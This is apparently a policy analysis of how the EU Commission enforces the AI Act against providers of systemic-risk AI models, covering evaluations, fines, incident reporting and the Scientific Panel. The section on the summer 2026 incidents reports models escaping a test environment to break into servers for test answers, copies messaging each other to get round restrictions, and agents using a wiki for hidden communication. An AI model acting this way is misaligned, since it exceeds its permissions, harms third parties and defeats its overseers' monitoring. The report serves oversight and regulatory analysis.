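CCIA Europe objected that access logs are a basic security measure, and that providers have a legal duty to protect systemic-risk models. Turning the logs off could also conflict with data protection or financial rules. It proposed that evaluators work in controlled environments that keep the logs but protect the confidentiality of the tests. As the association described it, the draft let the Commission order a company to disable and remove any access logging. The final regulation mentions only disabling it, and only to the extent necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

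The industry's concern is strongest where evaluators can access the model's weights. If an intruder stole an evaluator's password, the company would have less chance of noticing that someone was copying the model. The Commission could reduce this risk by having someone independent of the company keep the logs, but the regulation does not require this. CCIA Europe also asked for stronger rules on how the Commission protects sensitive information. The final regulation sets security conditions for outside experts but adds none for the Commission's own staff, who remain subject to the AI Act's general confidentiality and cybersecurity rules.

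An evaluation shows what a model can do today but gives only indirect evidence of what the company did before release. If officials found much stronger hacking abilities than the company had reported, the company could say that it had carried out every planned test but used less effective methods. The Commission would then have to show that those methods fell short of the state of the art, or use Article 91 again to demand the original records.

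### Requested measures and binding commitments

Once it has found a problem, the Commission can use Article 93 to request that the company correct it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it may ask the company to:

- take appropriate measures to comply with its duties;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

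The Act calls these measures requests, but a company that does not carry them out risks a fine. In the example, the Commission might ask the company to repeat the cyberattack tests and block certain uses until it has the results.

The AI Office may first hold another structured dialogue. If the company offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by changing their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

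Commitments could save a small office a lot of work, because officials would not have to prove every disputed fact. They would also take effect sooner than a fine that the company might challenge in court. Their value depends on how specific they are. A promise to "strengthen our testing" would let the company decide what counts as enough, whereas the Office could check a promise to repeat eight named tests by a certain date with an outside evaluator present. If the company broke a binding commitment, the Commission could reopen the case.

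Measures aimed at a single model can be easy to avoid. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could say it had solved the problem, or had shut the model down and moved to a different one. He thought regulators should focus on preventing a repeat, for example by restricting models' internet access until the company had dealt with the safety problem. In the example, withdrawing the model would do little good if the company then shortened its tests of the next one.

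The Commission's power over unreleased models is less certain, since a company cannot withdraw a model it has never offered for sale. The Commission told Soares that providers' duties on systemic risk last "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, called the Act product legislation, built on the idea that a company places something on the market.

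The Commission could more easily justify asking a company to improve its risk assessment during development, since the duty to assess those risks begins before release. But Soares found that legal experts disagree on how far the enforcement powers extend when an accident during testing affects a real system. The outcome of the first such case will probably depend on whether the Act's general exception for research protects the company.

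### Interim measures

Before it opens proceedings, the Commission may order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must first make a *prima facie* finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one on first examination.

In the example, shortened tests alone would probably not justify such an order. The case would be much stronger if officials also found that criminals were using the model to attack hospitals.

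CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to delete this power. It argued that the AI Act and general EU product rules allow interim measures only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot give the Commission a power that the Act does not. It also complained that companies would have no right to be heard first. If the power remained, the association wanted to limit it to cases with evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The Commission kept the power without adopting that wording or adding a right to be heard before an interim order.

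The industry's most serious legal objection is to the emergency ban. The Commission based the regulation on two articles of the Act that concern the arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings, and an emergency ban goes well beyond procedure. The Commission can reply that Article 93 already lets it ask for a model's withdrawal, so an interim order only imposes a lawful measure sooner. A company that received such an order would have good reason to challenge it in the EU courts.

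If the Commission stopped the supply of the model in the recruitment example, the software firm and the employer would lose their tool even if they had done nothing wrong. If the provider had published the model's weights, an order could stop it from distributing more copies but could not retrieve the ones people had already downloaded.

### Proceedings and the right to reply

The Commission opens formal proceedings to pursue a fine. It can use its investigative powers before then, so proceedings may open late in a case. Opening them does not mean that the Commission has established a breach.

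Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its *preliminary findings*, which set out the suspected breaches and the evidence. The company then has at least 21 days to answer in writing and submit its own evidence. The Commission need not consider anything that arrives after the deadline. If it decides against a fine, it closes the case with a formal decision. If the case began with a downstream provider's complaint, the Commission must let the complainant comment before closing it.

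The company can examine the Commission's file only after it has received the preliminary findings. It may see every document the findings mention, with other people's business secrets removed. Normally, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the complete file without redactions. The company has to name them in advance, and they may not pass on what they read. In exceptional cases the Commission may withhold a document even from them. The internal documents of the Commission, the Scientific Panel and national authorities are not open to inspection, although the Commission may disclose what it needs to prove a breach.

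In the example, the file might contain a rival's confidential test results, which the Commission used to judge whether the company's own tests were adequate. The outside experts could study the full results, but the company's engineers, who might be better able to spot a flaw in the comparison, would see only the redacted version.

CCIA Europe thought confidential material was too weakly protected and wanted access to it limited to a need-to-know basis. That would protect the rival in the example but make it harder for the accused company to defend itself. Providers have an interest in both confidentiality and a fair defence, since any of them may be accused or have its secrets in the file of a case against a competitor.

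The association also objected to several deadlines and limits. The draft allows at least 14 days for replies and limits them to 50 pages, according to the law firm CMS's article *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

| Rule | March 2026 draft | What CCIA Europe wanted | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days, with extensions possible |
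| Length of the answer | 50 pages | Exceptions for complex cases | 50 pages, not counting annexes that only supply evidence |
| Time to object before the Commission discloses information claimed as confidential | One week | Longer if there are many or complex documents | One week |
| Reopening a closed case | Possible at any time | Only on significant new evidence | Possible on several named grounds, such as misleading information, but the list is open-ended |
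| Live data from a model | The Commission chooses the method | No such power, or consultation with the provider | The Commission chooses, but may first invite the provider to suggest another method |

The 50-page limit leaves room for roughly 35,000 words, since a page may hold 4,700 characters. Technical evidence can also go into annexes. The 21-day deadline is a more serious constraint, because in that time the company has to request the file, have outside experts read it and write its answer. The Commission may allow more time but does not have to.

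### The size of the fine

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission can fine a provider for breaching the relevant provisions of the Act, failing to answer an information request properly, failing to carry out a requested measure, or refusing access for an evaluation. On the site's reading, breaches of those provisions probably include procedural ones, such as failing to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model.

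Sources disagree on the maximum fine. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of worldwide annual turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that fail to comply with an information request or deny access to a model. artificialintelligenceact.eu applies the general maximum, the higher of 3% of turnover or €15 million, to all four grounds for a fine, and Article 101 supports this. Christoph's figures match those in Article 99 for giving misleading information to national authorities or the bodies that certify AI systems, which may explain the confusion.

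| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 million | €0.6 million | €15 million | 75% |

For providers with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is the fixed amount of €15 million. A fine that large could bankrupt the smallest company in the table. EU law requires penalties to be proportionate, so the Commission would be unlikely to impose anything close to the maximum for a minor breach.

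The single maximum also affects whether companies cooperate. With Christoph's figures, the large company in the example would risk a fine of at most €100 million for withholding its test records, but up to €300 million if those records proved that it had broken its safety duties, so withholding them might be cheaper. With the same maximum for both, the limit is no longer lower for withholding records. A company might still withhold them in the hope that the Commission would treat a refusal more leniently than a proven safety breach.

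### How long the Commission has

The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. If the breach continues, the five years start when it ends. Information requests, requests for access to a model, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings restart the period. CCIA Europe wanted these steps to pause the period instead, and asked for a complete list of the actions that count. The final regulation keeps the restart and applies it to "any action" the Commission takes for its investigation or proceedings.

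Suppose the company in the example sends a misleading answer on 1 October 2027. If the Commission did nothing more, its right to fine the company for that answer would expire in October 2032. If it requested access to the model in October 2030, it would have until October 2035. Another request in 2034 would restart the five-year period, but the Commission would have to impose the fine by October 2037, because the total may not exceed ten years. Time the EU courts spend reviewing the Commission's decision does not count towards this limit.

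These rules help an office that cannot pursue every case at once, because a single letter can stop an older case from expiring. They also leave a company uncertain for years about whether the Commission will act. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to enforce it, and each step it takes to collect the money restarts that period.

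## What providers must report about themselves

Companies send the AI Office some information without a formal request: threshold notifications, serious-incident reports and, if they have signed the Code's safety and security chapter, a safety framework and a report on each model. This takes officials little effort, but the companies write the documents themselves and may leave out important facts or not know them.

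### The threshold notification

The two-week deadline for notifying the Commission usually runs from the day the provider knows that a model will pass 10^25 operations. For a language model, engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (words or parts of words), and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The provider normally chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, so the two weeks can begin before training does.

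Officials can repeat this calculation and compare the result with the hardware. Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 chips, each running at 40% of its maximum speed of 10^15 operations a second. Together they perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second, so the training run passes the threshold in about two weeks. If the run lasted three months and the company never notified the Commission, officials would have good reason to ask why.

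The Office sees the company's computing records only if the company supplies them. Outsiders can observe a large data centre but can't tell which model is being trained there. Uuk reports that the open letter of November 2026 therefore asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute use and evaluation results. The notification mainly establishes how large the model is, so it contains little about safety.

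### Safety frameworks and model reports

Under the Code, a provider must complete its *safety framework* within four weeks of the notification and give the AI Office access to it within five working days after that. The framework explains how the provider assesses and reduces systemic risks in general, including which risks it accepts, when it runs tests, what protections it adds as models become more dangerous, and who is responsible.

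The *model report* applies the framework to a particular model. It describes the model, explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, and includes test results and any available reports from outside evaluators. The company must submit it by the time it releases the model, but may take up to 15 more working days if it sends a shorter interim report first. It must update the report if its reasons for releasing the model no longer hold. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months.

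The Office does not approve models before release, so a model may have millions of users before any of the Office's roughly 40 safety specialists reads the report.

Suppose the provider that cut its cyberattack tests short has signed the Code. Officials could check whether its report covers cyberattacks, whether the tests match the framework, and whether the results support the decision to release the model. They could also compare the report with those of competitors, which few people outside the Office can do. If other companies had run a similar test for days and this provider had run it for an hour, officials would notice the difference. But if the provider falsely claimed to have completed the planned tests, its report could look normal.

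The Code requires companies to give the Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if it asks, so that officials can judge the tests themselves. Officials can spot a badly designed test from these samples but will seldom see rare behaviour. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found intrusions into three organisations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. If three of those runs caused the intrusions, five random samples would have had about a 1 in 9,400 chance of including one of them. The company must also hand over any runs that matter for understanding a systemic risk, but it can do so only if it finds them.

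Companies that have not signed the safety chapter, such as Meta, do not have to give the Office these two documents, so officials have to ask them for evidence.

The AI Office also chairs the Signatory Taskforce, a forum where companies that have signed the Code discuss how to apply it and comment on the Office's guidance. These discussions could make reports more consistent and easier to compare, but they are unlikely to uncover breaches, because a company has little reason to admit one in front of its competitors.

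### Serious-incident reports

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but doesn't give a number of days. The Code sets deadlines that depend on the harm:

| Type of harm | Days to send the first report after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 |
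| Death of a person | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 |

The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports cover what happened and when, what harm resulted, how the model was involved and what the company has done in response. The Commission published a template for them in November 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

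Officials can check whether a report is complete, whether the proposed remedy fits the cause, and whether the report matches what victims or cybersecurity agencies tell them. But they usually can't tell how many incidents the company hasn't reported. The deadlines also favour companies that monitor their models poorly, because a company that notices fewer incidents has fewer to report, and its reporting period starts later.

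### The incidents of summer 2026

The first major test of these rules involved an *AI agent*, a model that carries out tasks over many steps with little human direction. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that it had stopped an attack by such an agent. It had informed the police but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agent system had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

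Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. According to Faegre Drinker, the released model GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers to a security test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, did not believe OpenAI had intended any harm.

Anthropic found in its own test records that its Claude models had entered organisations' real systems without permission three times during cybersecurity tests. It announced the intrusions on 30 July.

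OpenAI's monitoring failed to catch the behaviour that led to the breach. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's analysis for the think tank CEP, recounts a talk that two OpenAI employees gave in August. Copies of a model had been leaving each other messages inside the company's systems and sharing ways around its restrictions. Staff did not find out until about two months later, because of an unrelated outage. They removed the messages and closed the gaps, but a model that was still running rebuilt the arrangement within two days.

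OpenAI's technical report of 26 August also showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This makes it harder to decide when a reporting period starts. An engineer may see a strange message weeks before anyone understands that a model has broken into another company. If the period started only when managers understood the breach, a company could gain time by investigating slowly.

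Another case became public around the start of September. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages for two months. The agents wrote about 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web.

### How the AI Office found out

Gao reports that Benifei urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, also criticised Europe's response as "silence".

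Commission officials gave a different account on 31 July. One told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission privately before the incidents became public, Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act of the Hugging Face breach.

Both accounts may be true. The AI Office does not automatically share confidential reports with members of the European Parliament, so Benifei could have learned of the breach from the blog post even though the Office already knew. The official did not say how long before publication the companies had made contact. If OpenAI did not yet know of its role when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, "public" must also refer to OpenAI's own announcement.

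The wiki case leaves more doubt about whether OpenAI reported in time. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the incident publicly on 5 September, and that the Commission confirmed two days later that it had received an incident report. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. According to The Next Web, Reuters had found that OpenAI's leadership knew of the incident weeks before the company said anything publicly. If the five-day deadline applied, a report sent in September was probably late.

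It is unclear whether any of the Code's deadlines applied. The Next Web notes that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. The Act's definition of a serious incident depends on harm, so it may not cover unintended model behavior that causes no damage. Such behavior can still give an early warning, because agents that can communicate for two months without their developer noticing could do the same while causing serious harm.

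### What the Commission asked next

The Commission began by seeking voluntary cooperation from the companies. At the end of July, officials expected them to send more information and said they would then consider whether to follow up formally. By 11 September its tone had changed. Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen.

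The documents the companies volunteered did not satisfy the Office, and by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Stanciuc reports that the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected any EU-based organisations.

Another set of questions had followed by late November. According to Uuk, the Commission asked:

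- how many incidents had occurred;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices;
- what they knew about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The Commission has not explained publicly what was missing from the first documents, but the later questions offer some clues. Four months after the first disclosure, officials were still asking how many incidents there had been. A detailed account of one breach does not show whether the company has looked for others. On 11 September, for example, researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had also attacked the software platform RubyGems in May, according to Cornelißen.

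The question about monitoring is harder to answer with documents. A company can describe its monitoring system and promise improvements, but the Office needs to know how often the system fails. To measure this, the company or an outside tester could plant known examples of misbehaviour and count how many the system catches.

Stanciuc reports that, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Whether the Commission can pursue that argument depends on how far the Act applies to unreleased models.

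### Does the research exemption cover a model that escapes?

The dispute is about Article 2(8), which exempts research and testing before release. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

Several provisions support the view that the Act does not apply. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) explains how three definitions combine. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU for the first time. On this reading, a company that has kept a model in its laboratory is not yet that model's provider.

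Küsters reaches the same conclusion about incident reports, because Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. Recital 25 of the EU AI Act also supports the exemption. It says that the law should respect scientific freedom and not undermine research, and it extends the exemption to work on future products.

The best argument against applying the exemption in the Hugging Face case is that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. The Digital SME Alliance points out that the model was available in Europe, so OpenAI had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. The exemption in Article 2(8) covers testing before release and does not clearly protect later tests of a product customers already use. OpenAI could reply that the unreleased model did most of the damage, but it would still have duties for GPT-5.6 Sol.

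Herbosch (2026) also argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If the next escape involved only unreleased models, the Commission would need a broader argument that it was reportable.

Article 2(8) may not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and a model that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, which does not fit an accidental escape well.

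The Commission told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might also count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Apollo Research, which tests advanced models, similarly argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys an AI system internally. This argument is stronger for a model that engineers use every day to write the company's software than for one that runs only in a closed test. Under Recital 97, systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties, but the recital excludes models used only for research before release.

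Risto Uuk told MLex that the Act "cannot be read as creating a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. A victim suffers the same damage whether or not the model was for sale, which is a strong reason to interpret the exemption narrowly. But courts also have to respect the wording, and companies need to know in advance which rules apply to their research. The wording favours the company if its model left the laboratory only by accident.

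Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that assessing each case separately was "not enough for legal certainty". He said the Act would need updating if the exemption did cover escaped models.

Küsters proposes that the Commission clarify how companies should report incidents that occur in testing before a model is released. It could do this through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate procedure. He points to aviation, where independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as normal operations. New guidance would be quicker than changing the law, but it would not bind the courts. A change to the Code would cover only the companies that accept it. Amending the Act would be the most reliable solution, but it could take years.

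### Why reporting systems miss incidents

Even a clear legal duty would probably leave many incidents unreported, judging by other fields. Hospitals that treat people insured by Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, must track harm to patients. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the US health department's inspector general compared cases of harm that doctors found in patients' records with the hospitals' incident reports. Staff had not reported 86% of these cases, often because they did not realise that they should.

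Employers also neglect simpler duties. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2021 that employers had filed no annual injury data for more than half of the workplaces they had to report on.

These percentages do not transfer directly to AI. The AI Office supervises a few dozen companies rather than thousands of hospitals, and the companies can record almost everything their models do. But someone has to notice the important parts of those records. Küsters argues that a warning sign is of little practical use as an alarm if it appears across millions of runs. Suppose a monitor catches every harmful run but also flags one harmless run in a thousand. If ten out of ten million runs were harmful, staff would have to find ten real alarms among about 10,000 false ones.

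*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written after California's governor asked for advice on regulating AI, recommends combining incident reporting with protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside researchers who test models, and more public information from developers. With these protections, employees can report what managers conceal and outside researchers can find what the company has missed.

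They also want authorities to act on incident reports under their existing powers and to identify where they need new ones. They think governments should be able to revise the thresholds for reporting duties as the technology changes. That could help when the first incidents show that a definition is too narrow, as with the wiki. But the reporting system they describe monitors harm after companies deploy their models, so lawmakers would have to extend it to cover escapes during testing. Lawmakers in US states with their own reporting rules must also decide whether to extend them this way.

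## The Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel's 60 experts can help officials judge whether a company's safety tests were good enough. They can also send the AI Office a qualified alert about a model without being asked.

Article 68 of the AI Act establishes the Scientific Panel and lists its tasks, and Article 90 covers alerts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the detailed rules.

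### Who the members are

The Commission selects the members for renewable two-year terms. Its *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asked for a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, and for expertise in at least one of eight areas. These include model evaluation, offensive cyber capabilities, the security of model weights and the measurement of training compute.

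The Panel should have between one and three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if suitable people apply. At least four-fifths of the members, or 48 of 60, must be nationals of these 30 countries. The European Commission's list of members includes 49, with at least one from every EU country but none from Liechtenstein. The other 11 members include two each from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States.

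In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), who advises Axel Voss in the European Parliament, criticised these quotas before the Commission chose the panel's members. He wrote that member states had pressed for the quotas when the Commission needed their approval for the implementing regulation. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply an expert on the most advanced models. He wanted the Commission to choose specialists wherever they came from, including outside evaluators who had tested companies' models and younger researchers with time to do the work.

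Appointing one member per country can take up half the seats, so the quotas restrict whom the Commission can choose. But it had hundreds of applicants, and the 11 places that went to people from elsewhere allowed it to appoint researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning. The Panel's breadth may also help with risks such as manipulation and discrimination, because understanding them requires more than knowledge of how models work.

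### Ties to AI companies

Members may not work for a provider of AI models or systems, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The condition about independence avoids excluding a professor just for paying for a chatbot subscription, which is also a contract with a provider.

Past ties do not disqualify anyone from joining the panel. Applicants had to declare their relevant jobs, consultancy and unpaid posts from the previous five years, any research funding for themselves or their institution, their current investments, and relevant circumstances of close family members. The Commission publishes these declarations. Miles Brundage, for example, worked at OpenAI until 2024. The rules required him to declare this, but he could still join.

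The rules are less clear about contracts that a member's employer holds. Another member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded the testing organisation Apollo Research. If such an organisation tests a model under contract with the model's developer, an expert who works there may have no personal contract with the developer but still have an interest in keeping it as a client. The Panel's secretariat has to identify and manage such conflicts.

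Zenner argued that the best experts often have some contact with industry, through research grants or paid testing, and that this is acceptable if enough other members have no such ties. That is reasonable for decisions of the whole Panel, but most tasks go to a group of about three people, where one member's conflict of interest can have much more influence.

### Who assigns and pays for the work

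The Commission assigns members to tasks after consulting the Panel's chair. It considers members' expertise, availability, possible conflicts of interest and security concerns, and must ask them before assigning them. It may appoint a *rapporteur*, who leads the task, and two contributors. The Commission can also ask members to evaluate models on its behalf, and they may have to leave a Panel task if the two would conflict.

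Rapporteurs and contributors receive a fee only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Members may begin work on an alert or another task on their own initiative, but they receive no fee for it. The Commission also reimburses members' travel, within its budget.

Under this arrangement, members can more easily work on questions the Office has already identified than on risks it has overlooked. Most members work in academia and have other duties. If each gave the Panel two days a month, together they would contribute 1,440 days a year, about as much as six or seven full-time officials. An unpaid member who wanted to spend three weeks testing a model would have to find much of that time elsewhere.

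### How a qualified alert works

The Panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model. In the second case, the alert can lead the Commission to designate the model as one.

Public information may be enough to support that kind of alert. Suppose a provider releases a model with 200 billion parameters and publishes a paper saying it was trained on 12 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of its training compute is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13) = 1.44 × 10^25 operations, which is above the 10^25 threshold. If the provider had not notified the Commission, a panel member could discover this without seeing internal documents.

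An alert must include the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and the reasons for the Panel's concern. It also needs the support of a simple majority of the members, which is 31 of 60. Because the majority is of all members, someone who does not vote has the same effect as someone who votes against:

| Share of voters who support the alert | Members who must vote for it to pass |
|---|---|
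| 100% | 31 |
| 90% | 35 |
| 80% | 39 |
| 70% | 45 |
| 60% | 52 |

The Panel's rules of procedure can allow a *silence procedure*, in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline. Absences would then be much less of an obstacle, but it is unclear whether silence can count towards the majority required for an alert.

Once the Panel sends a complete alert through a secure online interface, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. It can start by requesting information, evaluating the model or asking the company to take measures. Before doing so, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states.

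If the Office asks for more information before it decides, the alert counts as incomplete until the answer arrives. The wording suggests that the Office then has a new two-week period to decide, and the regulation does not limit how often it may ask.

The Office must make a decision on each alert, but it can close the alert without acting and does not have to give the Panel reasons. The regulation does not explicitly require anyone to publish the alert, so the public might never learn that the Panel had raised a concern.

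### How the Panel can obtain company documents

The Panel can ask the Commission to request documents from a company under Article 91 if it needs them for one of its tasks, but it cannot demand them directly. An appointed rapporteur must make the request, with the support of at least a third of the members, or 20 of 60. The rapporteur must show that the Panel cannot carry out the task without the documents and that the request covers no more than necessary.

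The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. It has two weeks from receiving the complete request to decide, and it can again ask for more information first. If it refuses, it must give the Panel its reasons. It must also report regularly to the AI Board on the requests it receives and how it decided them.

After the company has supplied the documents, only the rapporteur and contributors may see them, and only for a limited time. They must first explain how they will keep the material confidential. The Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

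| | Qualified alert | Request for company documents |
|---|---|---|
| Who can begin | Any member | A rapporteur whom the Commission has appointed to a task |
| Support needed | 31 of 60 members | 20 of 60 members |
| Time for the AI Office to decide | Two weeks from a complete alert | Two weeks from a complete request |
| Reasons if the Office does not act | Not required | Required |
| Possible result | An information request, an evaluation or measures against the risk | Access for the rapporteur and contributors |

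The document route has a lower voting threshold, but a member who starts work on an alert independently cannot request documents until the Commission appoints them as rapporteur. The Commission therefore has a say in both who may request documents and whether the Panel receives an answer.

The confidentiality rules also make it harder to vote on alerts. If three members found worrying test results in a company's documents, the other 57 would have to vote without reading them. They would have to trust their colleagues' judgement, unless the three could find public evidence of the same risk.

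### A hypothetical alert

Suppose the provider that cut its cyberattack tests short releases the model in January 2027. The provider states publicly that the model could break into only 5 of 50 deliberately vulnerable test programs. A Panel member who specialises in computer security buys ordinary access to the model and runs a similar test, and the model breaks into 30 of 50.

The member first has to rule out that the model had memorised the answers. It might have learned them from its training data if people had described the flaws online before the company trained it. The member therefore repeats the test with newly written programs and gets a similar result.

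This is good evidence that the model has a dangerous capability. But the member can't see the company's test records, how other customers use the model, or the model without its usual filters. The member can't tell whether the company shortened its tests, but this doesn't rule out an alert, which requires only a reasoned suspicion of a risk.

The next steps might look like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
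| 1 February | The member finishes testing and sends colleagues a draft alert. |
| 15 February | The vote closes with 33 in favour, 9 against and 18 not voting. The Panel sends the alert. |
| 26 February | Three days before its deadline, the AI Office asks for the full records of the tests. |
| 5 March | The member supplies them, and a new two-week period begins. |
| 19 March | The Office must decide whether to act. |

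By then almost seven weeks have passed since the member finished testing, and the model has remained on sale. If the Office requests the company's records, it must also give the company time to answer. The alert would have failed, with 30 in favour and 9 against, if three supporters had been too busy to take part.

A Panel member decides whether to investigate, the Panel decides whether to send an alert, and the AI Office decides whether to pursue it. Only the Commission can order an evaluation or impose a fine. If the Office acts, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures. The member who found the problem would be an obvious choice but has no right to be appointed.

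The Panel could instead try to get the company's records before voting on an alert. If the Office took two weeks to approve the request and the company had three weeks to reply, this would delay the vote by at least five weeks. For an urgent risk, it makes more sense to send an alert based on the public evidence and let the Office ask for the records.

### The first six months

In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the Panel's alerts to monitor models until its enforcement powers began in August 2026. But applications for the Panel did not close until mid-September 2025, and the Commission announced the appointments on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). As a result, there was no Panel to send alerts for the first ten of the twelve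 months before enforcement began.

The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair. After the summer's agent incidents, the Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control. It also discussed *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, and whether people can still monitor what advanced models do.

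Constantin reports that Virkkunen opened the meeting by describing the first information requests. The same day, she told Reuters that the AI Act could deal with rogue AI systems, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). She said the Panel's recommendations would inform the Commission's guidance to companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow for the evaluations.

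The Panel then contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. This is the clearest example so far of the Panel influencing enforcement. It probably took members little time, because an expert can suggest a good question in an afternoon.

Ó hÉigeartaigh briefed the AI Board on the Panel's work on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Five days later, the Panel met in person for the first time. Members discussed what work to start on evaluations, cyber risks, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and the AI Office invited them to propose further topics.

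The Commission mentions no formal opinion or qualified alert in its accounts of these meetings. Almost six months after the appointments, the Panel was still defining its first projects. The Panel did not have to send an alert about the summer's incidents, since the AI Office already knew of them and was questioning the companies. It is therefore too early to tell how readily the Panel would warn the Office about something new.

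### Dependence on the Commission

The Panel is more independent of AI companies than of the Commission. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, run the Panel's secretariat. The Commission appoints the chair on the members' recommendation, assigns and pays for tasks, and decides whether to renew members' terms. The Panel also needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure.

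In November, the Commission's list of Panel members still included Alessandro Abate, whom the Commission had appointed as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. If he holds both positions, he may vote on an alert that his colleagues then assess. The ban on contracts with providers does not cover this situation, but the general duty to be impartial does.

Members have some protection. They serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from anyone. Most have careers outside the Commission and do not depend on its fees. The Commission may dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality, but the regulation does not list disagreement with the AI Office as grounds for dismissal.

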